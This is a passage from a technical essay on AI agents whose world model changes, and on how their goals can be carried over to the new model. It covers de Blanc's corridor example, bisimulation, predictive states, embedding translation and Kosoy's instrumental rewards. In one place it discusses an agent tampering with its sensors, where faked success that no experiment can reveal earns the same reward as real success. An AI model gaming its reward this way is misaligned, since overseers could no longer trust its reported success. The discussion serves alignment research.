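The agent has to estimate these probabilities from experience, and it might choose whichever switch has flipped less often. After 100 uses of action $a$, it would choose the wrong switch about 41 per cent of the time, and after 1,000 uses about 23 per cent. It would need about 10,000 uses to reduce the risk to 1 per cent.

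More data about the new model doesn't help if the old model is inaccurate. If the agent had recorded the old switch's probability as 0.106 instead of 0.10, the second switch would be the closer match even with perfect knowledge of the new model. Such errors are likely, since an agent usually replaces its old model because the new one predicts better. A small error in the probability also leads to a large error in the reward, because states 01 and 10 exchange rewards of 0 and 1.

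Distances are the usual remedy for bisimulation's sensitivity to small changes, but they help only in part. Although they change gradually as the probabilities change, the agent still has to choose the nearest match, and this choice can jump from one switch to the other when their distances are nearly equal.

### Matching bodies and tasks

Experiments on simulated robots show that structure can work well for finding which states correspond, but symmetry can interfere. *Domain Adaptive Imitation Learning* looks for a correspondence that fits expert demonstrations in two domains, and calls two MDPs alignable if one reduces to the other. A reduction maps states to states and actions to actions. It must preserve the dynamics only along the paths an optimal policy takes, and it must not map a suboptimal choice in one MDP to an optimal choice in the other.

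The method learns the maps by training them against networks that distinguish translated transitions from real ones. The translated behaviour must also agree with that of the experts in the learner's own domain. The training data did not specify which moments in the demonstrations corresponded, and some demonstrations were twice as long as others. In three tests with a known answer, averaged over five runs, the method's maps had much smaller errors than those of the best competing method.

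| Domains to match | Error | Error of the best other method |
|---|---|---|
| a pendulum and another pendulum | 0.057 | 0.72 |
| a pendulum and a pole on a moving cart | 0.178 | 1.62 |
| a two-jointed arm and the same arm from another viewpoint | 0.092 | 5.12 |

In other tests, the system learned its maps from tasks in which an arm reached for a few goals. It then used those maps to imitate reaching for 12 new goals without further practice.

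The number of shared tasks an agent needs depends on which symmetries the tasks break. For two models with two switches each, the dynamics allow eight correspondences. If experts in both models show how to keep the first switch on, two remain, one of which reverses the second switch. If the experts also show how to keep the second switch on, only one remains. But the demonstrations rule out correspondences by revealing what the experts want, so the result isn't evidence that dynamics alone are enough to determine which states correspond.

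Fickinger and colleagues, whose method needs only one demonstration, compare recordings with the Gromov-Wasserstein distance, which doesn't require the two domains to share a space of states. If $x$ and $x'$ are moments in the expert's recording and $y$ and $y'$ are moments in the learner's, its square is

$$\min_u \sum_{x,x',y,y'} \big|d_E(x,x') - d_A(y,y')\big|^2\, u_{xy}\, u_{x'y'}.$$

Here $d_E$ and $d_A$ measure distances within each domain, and $u_{xy}$ is the strength of the match between $x$ and $y$. The distance between two behaviours is zero exactly when they are the same up to an isometry, meaning that some match preserves all the distances within the recordings. In the four-cell corridor, the distance between walking from cell 2 to the right end and walking from cell 3 to the left end is zero. The measure also ignores the order of moments within a recording.

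The first test was a maze and its mirror image, where every isometric copy of an optimal policy is also optimal, and the method succeeded. It also learned to swing up a pole on a cart from a demonstration with a pendulum, although the two systems have different numbers of dimensions. In the hardest test, a two-legged walker imitated a running cheetah. The walker learned to run forwards, as the task required, with some random seeds and backwards with others. This is the same mirror-image ambiguity as in the corridor, but in a much richer model, and nothing in the method favoured one direction over the other.

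Researchers still treat this as a standard approach. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents it as the way to imitate across domains whose states can't be meaningfully compared directly. For cases where a few matching pairs are known, the survey cites a method that uses them as anchors.

### Translating embeddings without a dictionary

The best results for matching by structure alone come from text embeddings. An embedding model turns each text into a list of several hundred numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Two models produce unrelated numbers for the same text, but the pattern of similarities between texts may be much the same in both. Jha, Zhang and colleagues used this pattern in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) to translate one model's embeddings into another's without any text that both models had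 embedded.

Their method, vec2vec, learned from a million passages embedded by one model and a different million embedded by the other. It trained networks to produce translations that resembled real embeddings, returned to their starting point when translated back, and preserved the similarities between pairs of texts. They tested each translation by finding the nearest of 8,192 real embeddings in the target model. Between pairs of text-only models, the nearest embedding belonged to the same text in 82 to 100 per cent of cases. For one pair, removing the similarity requirement reduced this score from 91 per cent to zero. Scores were much lower for translation to or from CLIP, a model also trained on images, ranging from zero to 72 per cent.

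These scores come from the best of several training runs, because the training was unstable. *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) replaces that training with a simpler procedure that needs only 60,000 sentences in total. It groups each model's embeddings into about 20 clusters, matches clusters between the models by comparing the similarities among clusters within each model, and then fits and refines a linear map. Its translations were right for 96 to 100 per cent of texts, although a few runs on one pair of models produced a map that was right only about 90 per cent of the time. One run took less than ten minutes on a CPU, compared with one to seven days on a GPU for vec2vec.

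These results support the reply that rich structures are rarely symmetric. If swapping some topics had left all the similarities unchanged, the procedure would have had no basis for choosing the right map over the swapped one. Language is evidently irregular enough to avoid this, at least for these models. But the models had all learned from human writing and represented it in similar detail, whereas an agent in an ontological crisis has two models that divide the world differently.

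Matching images with words is a closer comparison. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, matched ten categories of pictures with their ten names, using only the distances among the picture categories and the distances among the names. The best image model matched 80 per cent correctly on one dataset and 100 per cent on another, compared with 10 per cent expected from guessing. For larger problems, they selected categories they already knew were arranged similarly in images and words.

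They also found that a local optimum is not enough for a useful match. In a comparison of algorithms on ten categories, two that got stuck at local optima, with fits clearly worse than the best possible, matched only 34 and 38 per cent of the categories. One that always found the best possible fit matched all of them. Schnaus and colleagues name symmetry as one reason a match may be ambiguous. Another is that some concepts, such as freedom of speech, may appear in language but have no counterpart in images.

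Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, matched individual images and captions, again without any paired examples. Their score was the share of candidates that lay closer to a translated item than its true partner did, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Across 21 combinations of image and language models, their method averaged 0.154, compared with 0.223 for mini-vec2vec. CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned images, scored 0.0006. The unpaired method usually found the right kind of scene or object but not the right picture.

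In a rerun on pairs of text models, vec2vec averaged 0.41, close to chance, so the high scores that Jha and colleagues reported for their best runs don't show what a typical run achieves. Schnaus and colleagues point out, when discussing a test on brain scans, that one can't select the best run without known pairs.

They found that matching works better when the two sides have more similar geometry. Across pairs of models from seven scientific fields, a measure of this similarity explained 69 per cent of the variation in success. But computing this measure requires matching samples, and they call it an open problem to tell from unpaired data alone whether two sets of embeddings are similar enough to match. An agent with only its two world models would face the same problem. It could find the best-fitting correspondence but couldn't tell whether the fit was good enough to rely on when translating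 its goals.

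## Do shared sensors and actions settle the correspondence?

An agent that changes its model of the world keeps the same sensors and motors, and both the old and new models predict what the sensors will read after each motor command. De Blanc calls the possible readings the sensor alphabet and the possible commands the motor alphabet, and he treats both as fixed by the agent's body.

Sensor readings can therefore serve as labels in both models without circularity. The reward condition ruled out no maps because the new model's reward was unspecified, and the agent could define it to fit any map. But the new model already gives each sensor reading a probability in every state. If a map matches a state in which a warning light is usually on with one in which it is usually off, the agent can see that the map is wrong without knowing what it wants.

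### A light on one of the switches

Suppose a light shows whether the switch is on in the old model and whether the second switch is on in the new one. The dynamics left four functions from new states to old ones. The light rules out the function that reads the first switch, because it sends 10 to "on" although the light is off in 10. It also rules out both reversed functions, because they send 00 to "on" although the light is off there too. That leaves the function that reads the second switch, so the translated reward is 1 in 01 and 11.

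Even an unreliable light can rule out some of the functions. If it is right 90 per cent of the time in both models, it is lit with probability 0.9 in "on", 01 and 11, but only 0.1 in 10. All four functions remain possible only if the light is right exactly half the time.

The readings also don't have to differ in every state. In de Blanc's version of the four-cell corridor, the agent can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. The two middle cells look the same, but the agent can tell them apart by taking one step.

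| Cell | Reading now | Reading after a step left | Reading after a step right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left end | left end | neither |
| 2 | neither | left end | neither |
| 3 | neither | neither | right end |
| 4 | right end | neither | right end |

These readings also rule out the corridor's mirror image.

### States as predictions

*Predictive State Representations* (2012) describes a way to define states by such predictions. A test is a sequence of actions the agent could take and a sequence of readings that might result. The agent passes the test if taking those actions produces those readings, and it represents its state by the probabilities of passing tests. This definition refers only to actions and readings, so it carries over to any model with the same possible actions and readings.

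We call a model reduced if no two of its states give the same probability to every test. Suppose the old and new models are both reduced, and every state in either model gives the same test probabilities as some state in the other. Then there is exactly one way to match the states. If a new state matched two old states, those two would give the same probability to every test, and the old model would not be reduced. Similarly, two new states can't match the same old state, because the new model is reduced.

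This removes the symmetries that left several correspondences open. An automorphism that leaves actions and readings alone doesn't change the probability of any test, so in a reduced model it must send every state to itself. With the light on the second switch, reducing the two-switch model merges 00 with 10 and 01 with 11, because no test reveals the first switch. The two merged states match "off" and "on" in only one way. (Whether the agent could still care about the first switch is a separate question.)

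Barnett and Crutchfield, in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014), prove a uniqueness theorem that starts from histories of actions and readings instead of a given set of states. They group two histories together if they give the same probabilities for future readings under every sequence of future actions. Any other grouping that predicts as well as the full history must be a subdivision of this one. If a group contained histories with different predictions, its prediction would be an average of theirs, and averaging different distributions adds uncertainty. So the smallest grouping that loses no predictive information is unique, apart from histories of probability zero.

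Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) connect this result to bisimulation in *AI in a vat*. Their definition of bisimulation requires equal probabilities of readings instead of the usual equal rewards. They prove that if a model's states contain no information about future readings beyond what the history provides, merging its bisimilar states produces Barnett and Crutchfield's grouping.

The reduction can be drastic. In one of their examples, a robot can shuffle a deck of 13 cards or move the top card to the bottom, and it sees only the colour of the top card. The deck has about six billion arrangements. But until the robot has been through the whole deck, it can predict the next colour from the numbers of red and black cards it has seen since the last shuffle. Tracking those two numbers takes roughly 13² states.

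### Why every course of action counts

The tests must include actions the agent would never take. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* with a hidden bit that the agent can either hold or reset by a fair coin toss. After each action, the agent gets a noisy reading of the bit. Every reading during a long hold shifts the odds a little, so there are infinitely many predictive states. A controller that never holds more than twice before resetting encounters only finitely many of them.

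An agent that compares its models only on its usual actions might therefore merge states that a new plan needs to distinguish. To avoid this, it has to rely on each model's predictions about actions it has never tried.

### Hidden states can differ when all readings agree

The matching argument requires individual states to agree on every test. Two models can give the same probabilities for everything the agent will ever see without meeting this condition. *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability* (Shaw, Manderson and colleagues, 2026) constructs two such models of a system with three hidden states. The agent can sense whether the system is in state 1, reset it to state 1, or let it float to a random state. State 2 of the second model gives the same predictions as state 3 of the first. State 3 of the second model gives the same predictions as a mixture of states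 2 and 3 of the first model, with probabilities of 95 and 5 per cent.

| Chance of sensing state 1 after one float | from state 1 | from state 2 | from state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| first model | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| second model | 0.4 | 0 | 0.475 |

After the agent resets the system, both models give the same probabilities for the readings that follow, whatever the agent does. But no state in the second model makes the same predictions as state 2 of the first, so an agent whose goal was to be in state 2 has no equivalent state to aim for. Shaw and colleagues conclude that an agent can predict perfectly and still be unable to set goals on particular hidden states.

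Grouping histories avoids the problem because both models make the same predictions after every history. But the matched states are then states of the agent's knowledge, whereas the old goal may have been about the world.

Other work looks for conditions under which predictions do determine the hidden states. In *From Likelihood Convergence to Parameter Convergence in POMDPs*, Zhang, Amin and colleagues (2026) bound the error in a model's probabilities, up to a renaming of states, when the model fits the data almost as well as the truth does. In the simplest case, different distributions over hidden states must give different distributions of readings, and no action may erase information about where the agent was. The agent must also try every action and keep visiting every state. The four-cell corridor breaks the first two requirements, because its four cells give only three different readings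 and a step left from either cell 1 or cell 2 ends in cell 1. Zhang and colleagues extend their result to models with more states than readings and relax the condition on actions.

Computation can be an obstacle even when the agent knows both models completely. *On the Computational Complexity of Hidden Markov Model Identification* (2026) considers models with hidden states and no actions. Deciding whether two such models are the same up to renaming their states is as hard as deciding whether two graphs are the same up to renaming their nodes (graph isomorphism), for which no polynomial-time algorithm is known. The task is easier if every state makes different predictions, because the agent can then match states by comparing their predictions for the same tests.

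### De Blanc's method

De Blanc's method doesn't require the two models to agree exactly. For each command $x$, a model has a matrix $T^x$ whose columns give the probabilities of the next state from each current state. It also has a matrix $A$ whose columns give the probabilities of the sensor readings in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model, which has $n_0$ states, and the subscript 1 marks the new model, which has $n_1$ states.

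As before, $\phi$ gives each new state a probability distribution over old states, here written as an $n_0 \times n_1$ matrix. De Blanc adds a second map from old states to new ones, which he calls $\phi^{-1}$ although it need not be a true inverse. He wants the maps to depend only on the models' structure, not on how their states are named. If the models are identical up to renaming, $\phi$ should be an exact correspondence, and if they are nearly identical, it should be nearly exact.

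With both maps, either model can simulate the other. To predict the effect of command $x$ on a state in the new model, the agent translates the state into the old model, applies the old transition matrix and translates the result back. The combined matrix $\phi^{-1} T_0^x \phi$ should be close to $T_1^x$. The old model's readings for translated states, $A_0\phi$, should be close to $A_1$. The same should hold in the other direction.

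De Blanc measures closeness with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which for a true distribution $P$ and an approximation $Q$ is

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P_i \ln \frac{P_i}{Q_i}.$$

For two matrices, he adds up the divergences of their columns. The maps should then minimise

$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1} T_0^x \phi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0 \phi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi\, T_1^x \phi^{-1}) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1 \phi^{-1}).$$

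The formula printed in his paper has $\phi^{-1}A_0\phi$ and $\phi A_1\phi^{-1}$ in the sensor terms. Those products are undefined in his example, because the rows of $A_0$ stand for three readings and $\phi^{-1}$ can act only on four cells. The form used here comes from the text just before the formula.

To find the maps, de Blanc uses hill-climbing, which starts from random values and keeps making small changes that improve the total.

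### Four cells become five

De Blanc tests the method on an agent that believes it is in the four-cell corridor and wants to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The sensors still show only the left end, the right end or neither. His intuition is that the agent should go to the new right end or, "stretching plausibility a bit", stand one step short of it. In the best result of ten runs, $\phi$ sent the new cells to the old ones with these probabilities:

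| From | to old cell 1 | to old cell 2 | to old cell 3 | to old cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| new cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| new cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| new cell 3 | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 |
| new cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| new cell 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The second map, $\phi^{-1}$, sent the old cells to the new ones:

| From | to new cell 1 | to new cell 2 | to new cell 3 | to new cell 4 | to new cell 5 |
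|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| old cell 2 | 0.014 | 0.715 | 0.270 | 0 | 0 |
| old cell 3 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.283 | 0.715 | 0 |
| old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

$\phi$ maps the new end cells to the old end cells, maps cells 2 and 4 to the old middle cells, and splits the new middle cell almost equally between those two. The translated utility is 1 at the new right end and 0 elsewhere, as de Blanc hoped.

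He also observes that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the starting point. This is true of the ends but not of the new middle cell, which returns to itself with probability only 0.276 and to each of its neighbours with probability about 0.36. (In the other round trip, from old to new and back, one printed entry is 0.137 where the two maps above give 0.001.)

The simulated steps are even less accurate. The next table shows the probability that the old model, when used with these maps, assigns to the cell where the agent actually ends up.

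| New cell | After a step left | After a step right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.27 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 1 |

In the simulation, a step left from the middle cell most likely leads to the left end, with probability 0.51, although the agent is really two steps away from it.

These errors didn't affect the goal, because the goal cell had a unique sensor reading. If the agent had wanted to be in old cell 3, the same $\phi$ would give the five new cells utilities of 0, 0, 0.496, 1 and 0. An agent can't stand still in the middle of this corridor, so the old agent could be in cell 3 only every other step, and it was indifferent between stepping to cell 2 and stepping to cell 4. In the new corridor, the agent averages about 0.75 utility per step by alternating between cells 4 and 3, but only 0.5 by alternating between cells 4 and 5. The translation has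 therefore given it a preference for one side that it didn't have under the old goal.

### No exact map between the corridors

A better search would not have found a perfect match, because no homomorphism from the five-cell corridor to the four-cell one exists. Suppose $f$ were one, with action names unchanged. A step left from new cell 1 has no effect, so the same must be true of $f(1)$, and the only such old cell is cell 1. Stepping right from there repeatedly gives

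$$f(2) = 2, \quad f(3) = 3, \quad f(4) = 4, \quad f(5) = 4.$$

The last value is 4 because a step right from the old right end has no effect. A step left from new cell 5 leads to new cell 4, which $f$ sends to old cell 4, but a step left from $f(5)$ leads to old cell 3. The two results should be the same, so $f$ can't exist.

Renaming actions doesn't help. New cell 1 could then also map to the old right end, but the same argument applies in mirror image. Both actions from new cell 5 lead to cells that map to the same old end, whereas the two actions from that end lead to different cells.

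De Blanc allows probabilities, but that doesn't bring his total down to zero either. In the new corridor, a step left can end in any of four cells, and each is the certain result from some starting cell. The simulated step passes through the old corridor, where a step left can end in only three cells, and translating three cells back can't produce four different certain outcomes.

The sensor readings also disagree. After three steps right from the left end, an agent senses the right end in the old model but not in the new one. An agent that made this walk would have evidence for the fifth cell, and that evidence rules out an exact match.

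This is the usual situation, because agents mostly replace a model when another one predicts better. The light on the second switch allowed an exact match only because the two models predicted the same readings, so no reading could have given the agent a reason to believe in a first switch. Agents do sometimes adopt a simpler theory that makes the same predictions, as in giving up absolute space. Outside such cases, the uniqueness result does not apply, and the agent has to choose among imperfect matches.

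### Which errors matter

De Blanc's total weights the errors of all states equally, regardless of how often the agent visits them or how much they matter to its goal. Suppose one candidate map is exact on the goal state but has an error of 0.01 on each of a hundred unimportant states. Another is exact on those hundred states but has an error of 0.5 on the goal state. Their totals are 1 and 0.5, so the method picks the second map, even though it gets the goal state wrong.

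The balance between the terms is also arbitrary. Each command adds another pair of transition terms, while there is only one pair of sensor terms. For an agent with a hundred commands, the chosen correspondence could match readings poorly in exchange for matching transitions slightly better.

Researchers who train world models for planning have run into the same problem. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) found that a model's one-step prediction accuracy does not always correlate with how well an agent using it controls a system. Grimm and colleagues point out that the usual training loss ignores policies and values, so a model with limited capacity ends up as a compromise across all of them.

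One remedy is value-aware model learning, which penalises a prediction error by the difference it makes to a value function. The model may then be wrong in ways that don't matter for value, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains. The main obstacle, according to *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), is that the value function is not known while the model is still being learned. A later version of the method uses the current estimate of the value function, and updates the model and the estimate in turn. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proposes training both the model and the policy to optimise the return in the real environment.

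In these settings the environment supplies rewards that can correct a bad estimate. An agent in an ontological crisis could estimate values only from the reward it had just translated, so a mistake in the translation would also distort the weights meant to correct it.

It does know which old states matter, and could weight the terms that test the old model's columns by how much those states matter. The new states would have to take their weights from their old counterparts under $\phi$. But then mapping a badly fitting new state to an old state with no weight could reduce the total, and the new state would look unimportant because it was hard to match.

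### Local optima and the choice of divergence

De Blanc's program found several local optima in its ten runs, and he doesn't say how many runs reached the best one. The agent can compare the runs itself because the total doesn't involve a reward. With the corrected sensor terms, the matrices he printed have a total of about 6.88. Under $\phi^{-1}$, old cell 2 gives 0.014 to new cell 1. Moving that 0.014 to new cell 2 lowers the total to 6.82 without making any term worse, so the best run stopped a little short of an optimum.

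The two maps for the corridors have 40 entries together. For two models with a thousand states each, they would have two million, and de Blanc acknowledges that his method isn't tractable for large models. Shaw and colleagues saw a related failure in expectation-maximisation, a standard algorithm for fitting hidden-state models to data. In their experiments, it consistently converged to a local optimum that predicted the readings correctly but had the wrong transition and observation probabilities.

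De Blanc doesn't argue for using the Kullback-Leibler divergence rather than another measure, and the choice can change the translated goal. This divergence is infinite whenever the approximation gives zero probability to something that can happen, which is why his solution spreads probability when mapping the middle cell. If we swapped $P$ and $Q$, every pair of maps would have an infinite total, because each step in the corridor has only one possible outcome and putting any probability on another would make the divergence infinite.

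We could instead add up the probability of wrong outcomes in the simulations, so that lower scores are better. De Blanc's maps then score about 4.6. Maps that match cells by counting from the left score 4 if new cells 4 and 5 both go to the old right end and the old right end goes to new cell 5. These maps reward the agent for standing in either of the last two cells. Another set of maps sends each end to the matching end, the new middle cell to old cell 2, and new cell 4 to old cell 3. These maps also score 4 if old cells 2 and 3 go back to new cells 2 and 4, but they reward the agent only at the right end. The two translations therefore tie under this measure, even though they give the agent different goals.

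## What happens to values that make no observable difference?

A model that merges two states can't represent a value that distinguishes them. For example, suppose there are two switches and a light that shows only whether the second is on. A model reduced to what the agent can predict can't represent a reward of 1 whenever the first switch is on.

The agent can lose a reason to act here, even though it could never see whether it had succeeded. Suppose it starts out certain that the first switch is on. If it always takes action $a$, the switch is on with probability 0.9 after one step, 0.82 after two and 0.756 after three. If it takes $b$ even once, the probability drops to 0.5 and stays there. So the agent should take $a$. But in the merged model, with rewards averaged over each block, every state is worth 0.5 and the agent has no preference between the two actions.

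### Two hypotheses and one observation

In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, Kosoy (2019) uses a starker example to argue that some hidden rewards are not worth including. An agent begins in a state worth 0.5. Each later state is either "good", worth 1, or "bad", worth 0, but they all look the same to the agent. The agent considers two hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | Action + leads to | Action − leads to |
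|---|---|---|
| first | good | bad |
| second | bad | good |

The best policy is to always choose + under the first hypothesis and to always choose − under the second, but no experience can make either hypothesis more likely than the other. If the agent starts out thinking they are equally likely and $\gamma$ is 0.9, every policy has an expected value of 5. An agent that knew which hypothesis was true would get 9.5. The difference of 4.5 is called regret, and the agent can't reduce it by learning.

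We could try to avoid the problem by replacing the hidden reward with its expected value given everything the agent has seen, which is 0.5 at every step. Kosoy shows that this leaves the expected value of every policy unchanged. But it also removes the regret from the calculation, because the agent that knows the truth now gets 0.5 per step too.

Kosoy argues that "good" and "bad" are only names in a model. She compares them to a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose existence and condition have no effect on how the world behaves. She contrasts this with Alice, who lives in Dominica and gives money to prevent malaria in Africa. Alice may never see the person she saves, but someone could check on that person. Kosoy wants to allow goals like Alice's and exclude goals about the monster.

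### States defined by what would follow

She does this by attaching rewards to "instrumental states". A one-step instrumental state gives the probability of each observation after each action. A two-step instrumental state also specifies the next one-step instrumental state for each action and possible observation. Extending this to infinitely many steps gives a full instrumental state, which specifies what the agent would observe under any course of action. As with predictive states, which are defined by tests, two situations that no experiment can distinguish are the same instrumental state.

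An instrumental reward function gives each instrumental state a number and has to be continuous and affine. Continuity means that if two instrumental states agree for longer and longer before they diverge, their rewards get closer and closer. Affine means that for any instrumental states $\mu$ and $\nu$ and any probability $p$,

$$R(p\mu + (1-p)\nu) = p\,R(\mu) + (1-p)\,R(\nu).$$

The second condition rules out more than it appears to. For example, an agent might face either of two boxes, each with two buttons that flash green or red when pressed. Each box burns out after one press. The first box is equally likely to have two green buttons or two red ones. The second has one green button and one red one, with the green one equally likely to be on the left or the right. Whichever button the agent presses on either box, it has a 50% chance of seeing green, so the two boxes are in the same instrumental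 state.

A reward of 1 for two green buttons and 0 for anything else would make the first box worth 0.5 and the second worth 0. This reward isn't affine, so Kosoy's definition excludes it. The definition allows a reward equal to the number of green buttons, because both boxes have one green button on average.

### Rewards that an experiment can estimate

Kosoy proves that the permitted rewards are exactly those that some experiment can estimate without bias. An experiment consists of a rule for choosing actions that is certain to stop eventually in any environment, and a bounded score for each possible record of what happened. Its expected score is a continuous affine function of the instrumental state in which it began. Conversely, every continuous affine reward between 0 and 1 equals the expected score of some experiment with scores between −2 and 2.

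For example, the agent can estimate how many of the two buttons are green by pressing one at random and scoring 2 if it flashes green and 0 if it doesn't. If only one button is green, each score is wrong, but the scores average to 1, which is correct.

In the first half of the proof, mixing two starting states mixes the possible records in the same proportions, and therefore the expected scores. Since the experiment rarely runs for very long, two states that agree for a long time have nearly equal expected scores. In the second half, Kosoy approximates the reward by functions of the first few steps, and an experiment can estimate each function. The full reward is a first approximation plus a series of ever smaller corrections. The agent picks one of these terms at random, runs the experiment for it, and scales up the score to compensate for the terms it skipped.

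The experiment estimates the reward of the state that existed before it began, and may destroy that state. Kosoy imagines an agent that wants paperclips and uses levers to shape scrap metal inside a closed box. Opening a shutter shows the metal but also sets off machinery that ruins whatever the agent has made. The agent can open the shutter now and then to learn which levers work, but it must keep the shutter closed most of the time to have any paperclips.

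### Gold and silver balls

In another of her examples, a robot has to sort solid gold and solid silver balls by weight. It can see the colour, size and position of every ball, but it doesn't know which metal is heavier. The robot therefore can't see the reward even though the state is fully visible, because "gold" is so far only a label. It can learn what the label implies for its goal by weighing a few balls.

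For problems of this kind, Kosoy proves that an agent can learn to do almost as well as one that knew the truth from the start. Its average loss per step shrinks to zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The proof assumes that no mistake is irreversible and that the experiments have a bounded expected length.

A goal written this way doesn't need translating. The agent can use a model's probabilities to calculate the instrumental state of any state in it, as long as the model has the same actions and observations. The reward is therefore defined on every such model, and the agent never has to choose a $\phi$. The robot can replace its theory of metals with a theory of atoms and keep the same goal, because both theories predict what the scales will read.

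This also helps when states have no exact match. In the pair of three-state models that Shaw and colleagues constructed, state 3 of the second model makes the same predictions as a mixture of 95% state 2 and 5% state 3 of the first. If an instrumental reward is 1 in the first model's state 2 and 0 in its state 3, it must be 0.95 in the second model's state 3.

De Blanc rejected goals about percepts partly because an agent might tamper with its sensors. An instrumental reward is less vulnerable to tampering, since it depends on what the agent would observe under every course of action, including inspecting the sensors. But if no experiment would reveal the tampering, the faked success and the real one are the same instrumental state and earn the same reward.

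### Goals that outlast the agent

Kosoy points out that her definition doesn't handle death well. A bodyguard robot may have to block a bullet with its own body, and the value of doing so depends on whether the person it protects survives. But an instrumental state describes an endless sequence of actions and observations, and a destroyed robot no longer acts or observes.

We could add a special observation that the robot receives forever after its destruction. Every way of being destroyed would then be the same instrumental state with the same reward, so the robot couldn't prefer dying in a successful rescue to dying in a failed one. If the reward could also depend on past observations, the robot could value having stepped in front of the bullet, but not what happened afterwards. Kosoy also finds that rewards of this broader kind can make any behaviour optimal.

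Alternatively, the robot could model itself as a ghost that can still watch the world after the robot is destroyed, but cannot affect it. Kosoy thinks an AI that has monitored a room by camera might form such a hypothesis, since it is simple to predict that the video will continue, but she calls the idea "a very fragile construct". Another option is to allow unobservable rewards, with many "dead" states that look the same but differ in reward. This handles the bodyguard case easily, but the agent is no longer guaranteed to be able to learn. Kosoy suggests that an adviser who knows which deaths are worthwhile might restore the guarantee, but leaves the proof to future work.

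### Does de Blanc's map give such a reward?

Kosoy also doubts that de Blanc's map produces an instrumental reward, because she sees no reason why it should respect the affine condition. In his corridors, the condition rules out no rewards, because the four old cells and five new ones differ enough in their predictions that any rewards for the nine cells fit some instrumental reward function. A simple experiment expresses his translated goal. The agent steps left, then right, and scores 1 if it senses neither end after the first step and the right end after the second. It scores 1 only if it starts at the right end of the old or new corridor.

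The doubt matters for models in which one state predicts the same as a mixture of others. Its reward must then be the same mixture of their rewards, and no term in de Blanc's total enforces this. (Kosoy has several ideas for extending a reward from one model to all instrumental states, but his map isn't among those she recommends.)

### Values about inferred things

Restating a goal in terms of possible observations may change what the goal is about. John Wentworth argues in *The Pointers Problem* (2020) that human values concern latent variables, the parts of a person's model that the person infers rather than observes. Trees, cars and other people's feelings are examples. People want others, including those they will never meet or think about, to be happy and not just look happy.

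Wentworth imagines an AI that learns what someone wants by asking them to rank pictures of possible worlds. In some of these worlds, a genocide is happening in an obscure country. The person ranks such a world low if the pictures include news reports of mass graves, but otherwise doesn't notice the genocide. So the AI concludes that people prefer genocides to stay out of the news.

Watching what people do wouldn't correct this, because their choices depend only on their estimates of the latent variables. It also wouldn't show how much someone values the happiness of people their choices never affect.

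The pointers problem, as Wentworth defines it, is to find which variables in the world or in another model, if any, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model. An AI that uses the person's own model may predict badly, but a better model may lack the variables the person cares about. Someone who wants ghosts to be happy has a goal with no counterpart in a model without ghosts. Other latent variables should have counterparts more often. An alien with a very different model could still notice the pattern we call "tree", because examining one tree helps to predict what others are like.

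If Wentworth is right, an instrumental reward would replace many human values with something related. How much this matters depends on why the thing someone cares about is unobserved. The genocide is unobserved, but a visitor to the country could find the graves, so an instrumental reward can count it. In a later comment, Wentworth gives a harder case, in which someone pays to have their name engraved on a spacecraft that then leaves the solar system. They want the name to be there, but may never learn whether it is.

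| What the agent cares about | Can it still run an experiment? | Does other evidence favour an answer? |
|---|---|---|
| a genocide in a distant country | yes | yes |
| a name on a spacecraft that has left | no | yes |
| a colony too far away to send a message back | no | yes |
| "good" or "bad" in the two-hypothesis example | no | no |

The colony comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Belief in the Implied Invisible* (2008). A ship sets off for a distant supercluster, and by the time it arrives, the expansion of the universe prevents any signal from returning. Yudkowsky argues that we should still believe the colonists exist, because their continued existence follows from laws of physics that we have tested on many other things, and their vanishing would require an extra law. He calls this belief in the "implied invisible" and contrasts it with belief in an "additional invisible", such as a monster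 that eats photons once nobody can detect them.

*The Fabric of Real Things* (2012) considers a related test for whether a statement can be true or false at all. The statement must be about something we can reach from ourselves by following causal links forwards or backwards. We saw the shipyard, and the shipyard built the ship, so statements about the ship pass even after it is out of range. Statements about a monster with no causal links to anything we know would fail.

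### Two machines that do the same thing

Consciousness researchers disagree about whether systems that behave alike can differ in something that matters. Integrated information theory (IIT) starts from claims about experience, such as that each experience is a unified whole, and derives from them a quantity, Φ, that is meant to measure how conscious a system is. Φ depends on how the system's parts influence one another. If influence runs in only one direction, without feedback, Φ is zero.

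*Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* (Hanson and Walker, 2019) compares two machines, each with two parts that can be 0 or 1. In the first machine, one part becomes the AND of both parts and the other becomes the OR, so each part influences the other. In the second machine, the first part copies itself and the second becomes the OR of both, so the second part never influences the first. The states of the two machines match one to one.

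| AND/OR machine | Next state | Matching state of the COPY/OR machine | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 00 | 00 | 00 |
| 11 | 11 | 01 | 01 |
| 01 | 01 | 11 | 11 |
| 10 | 01 | 10 | 11 |

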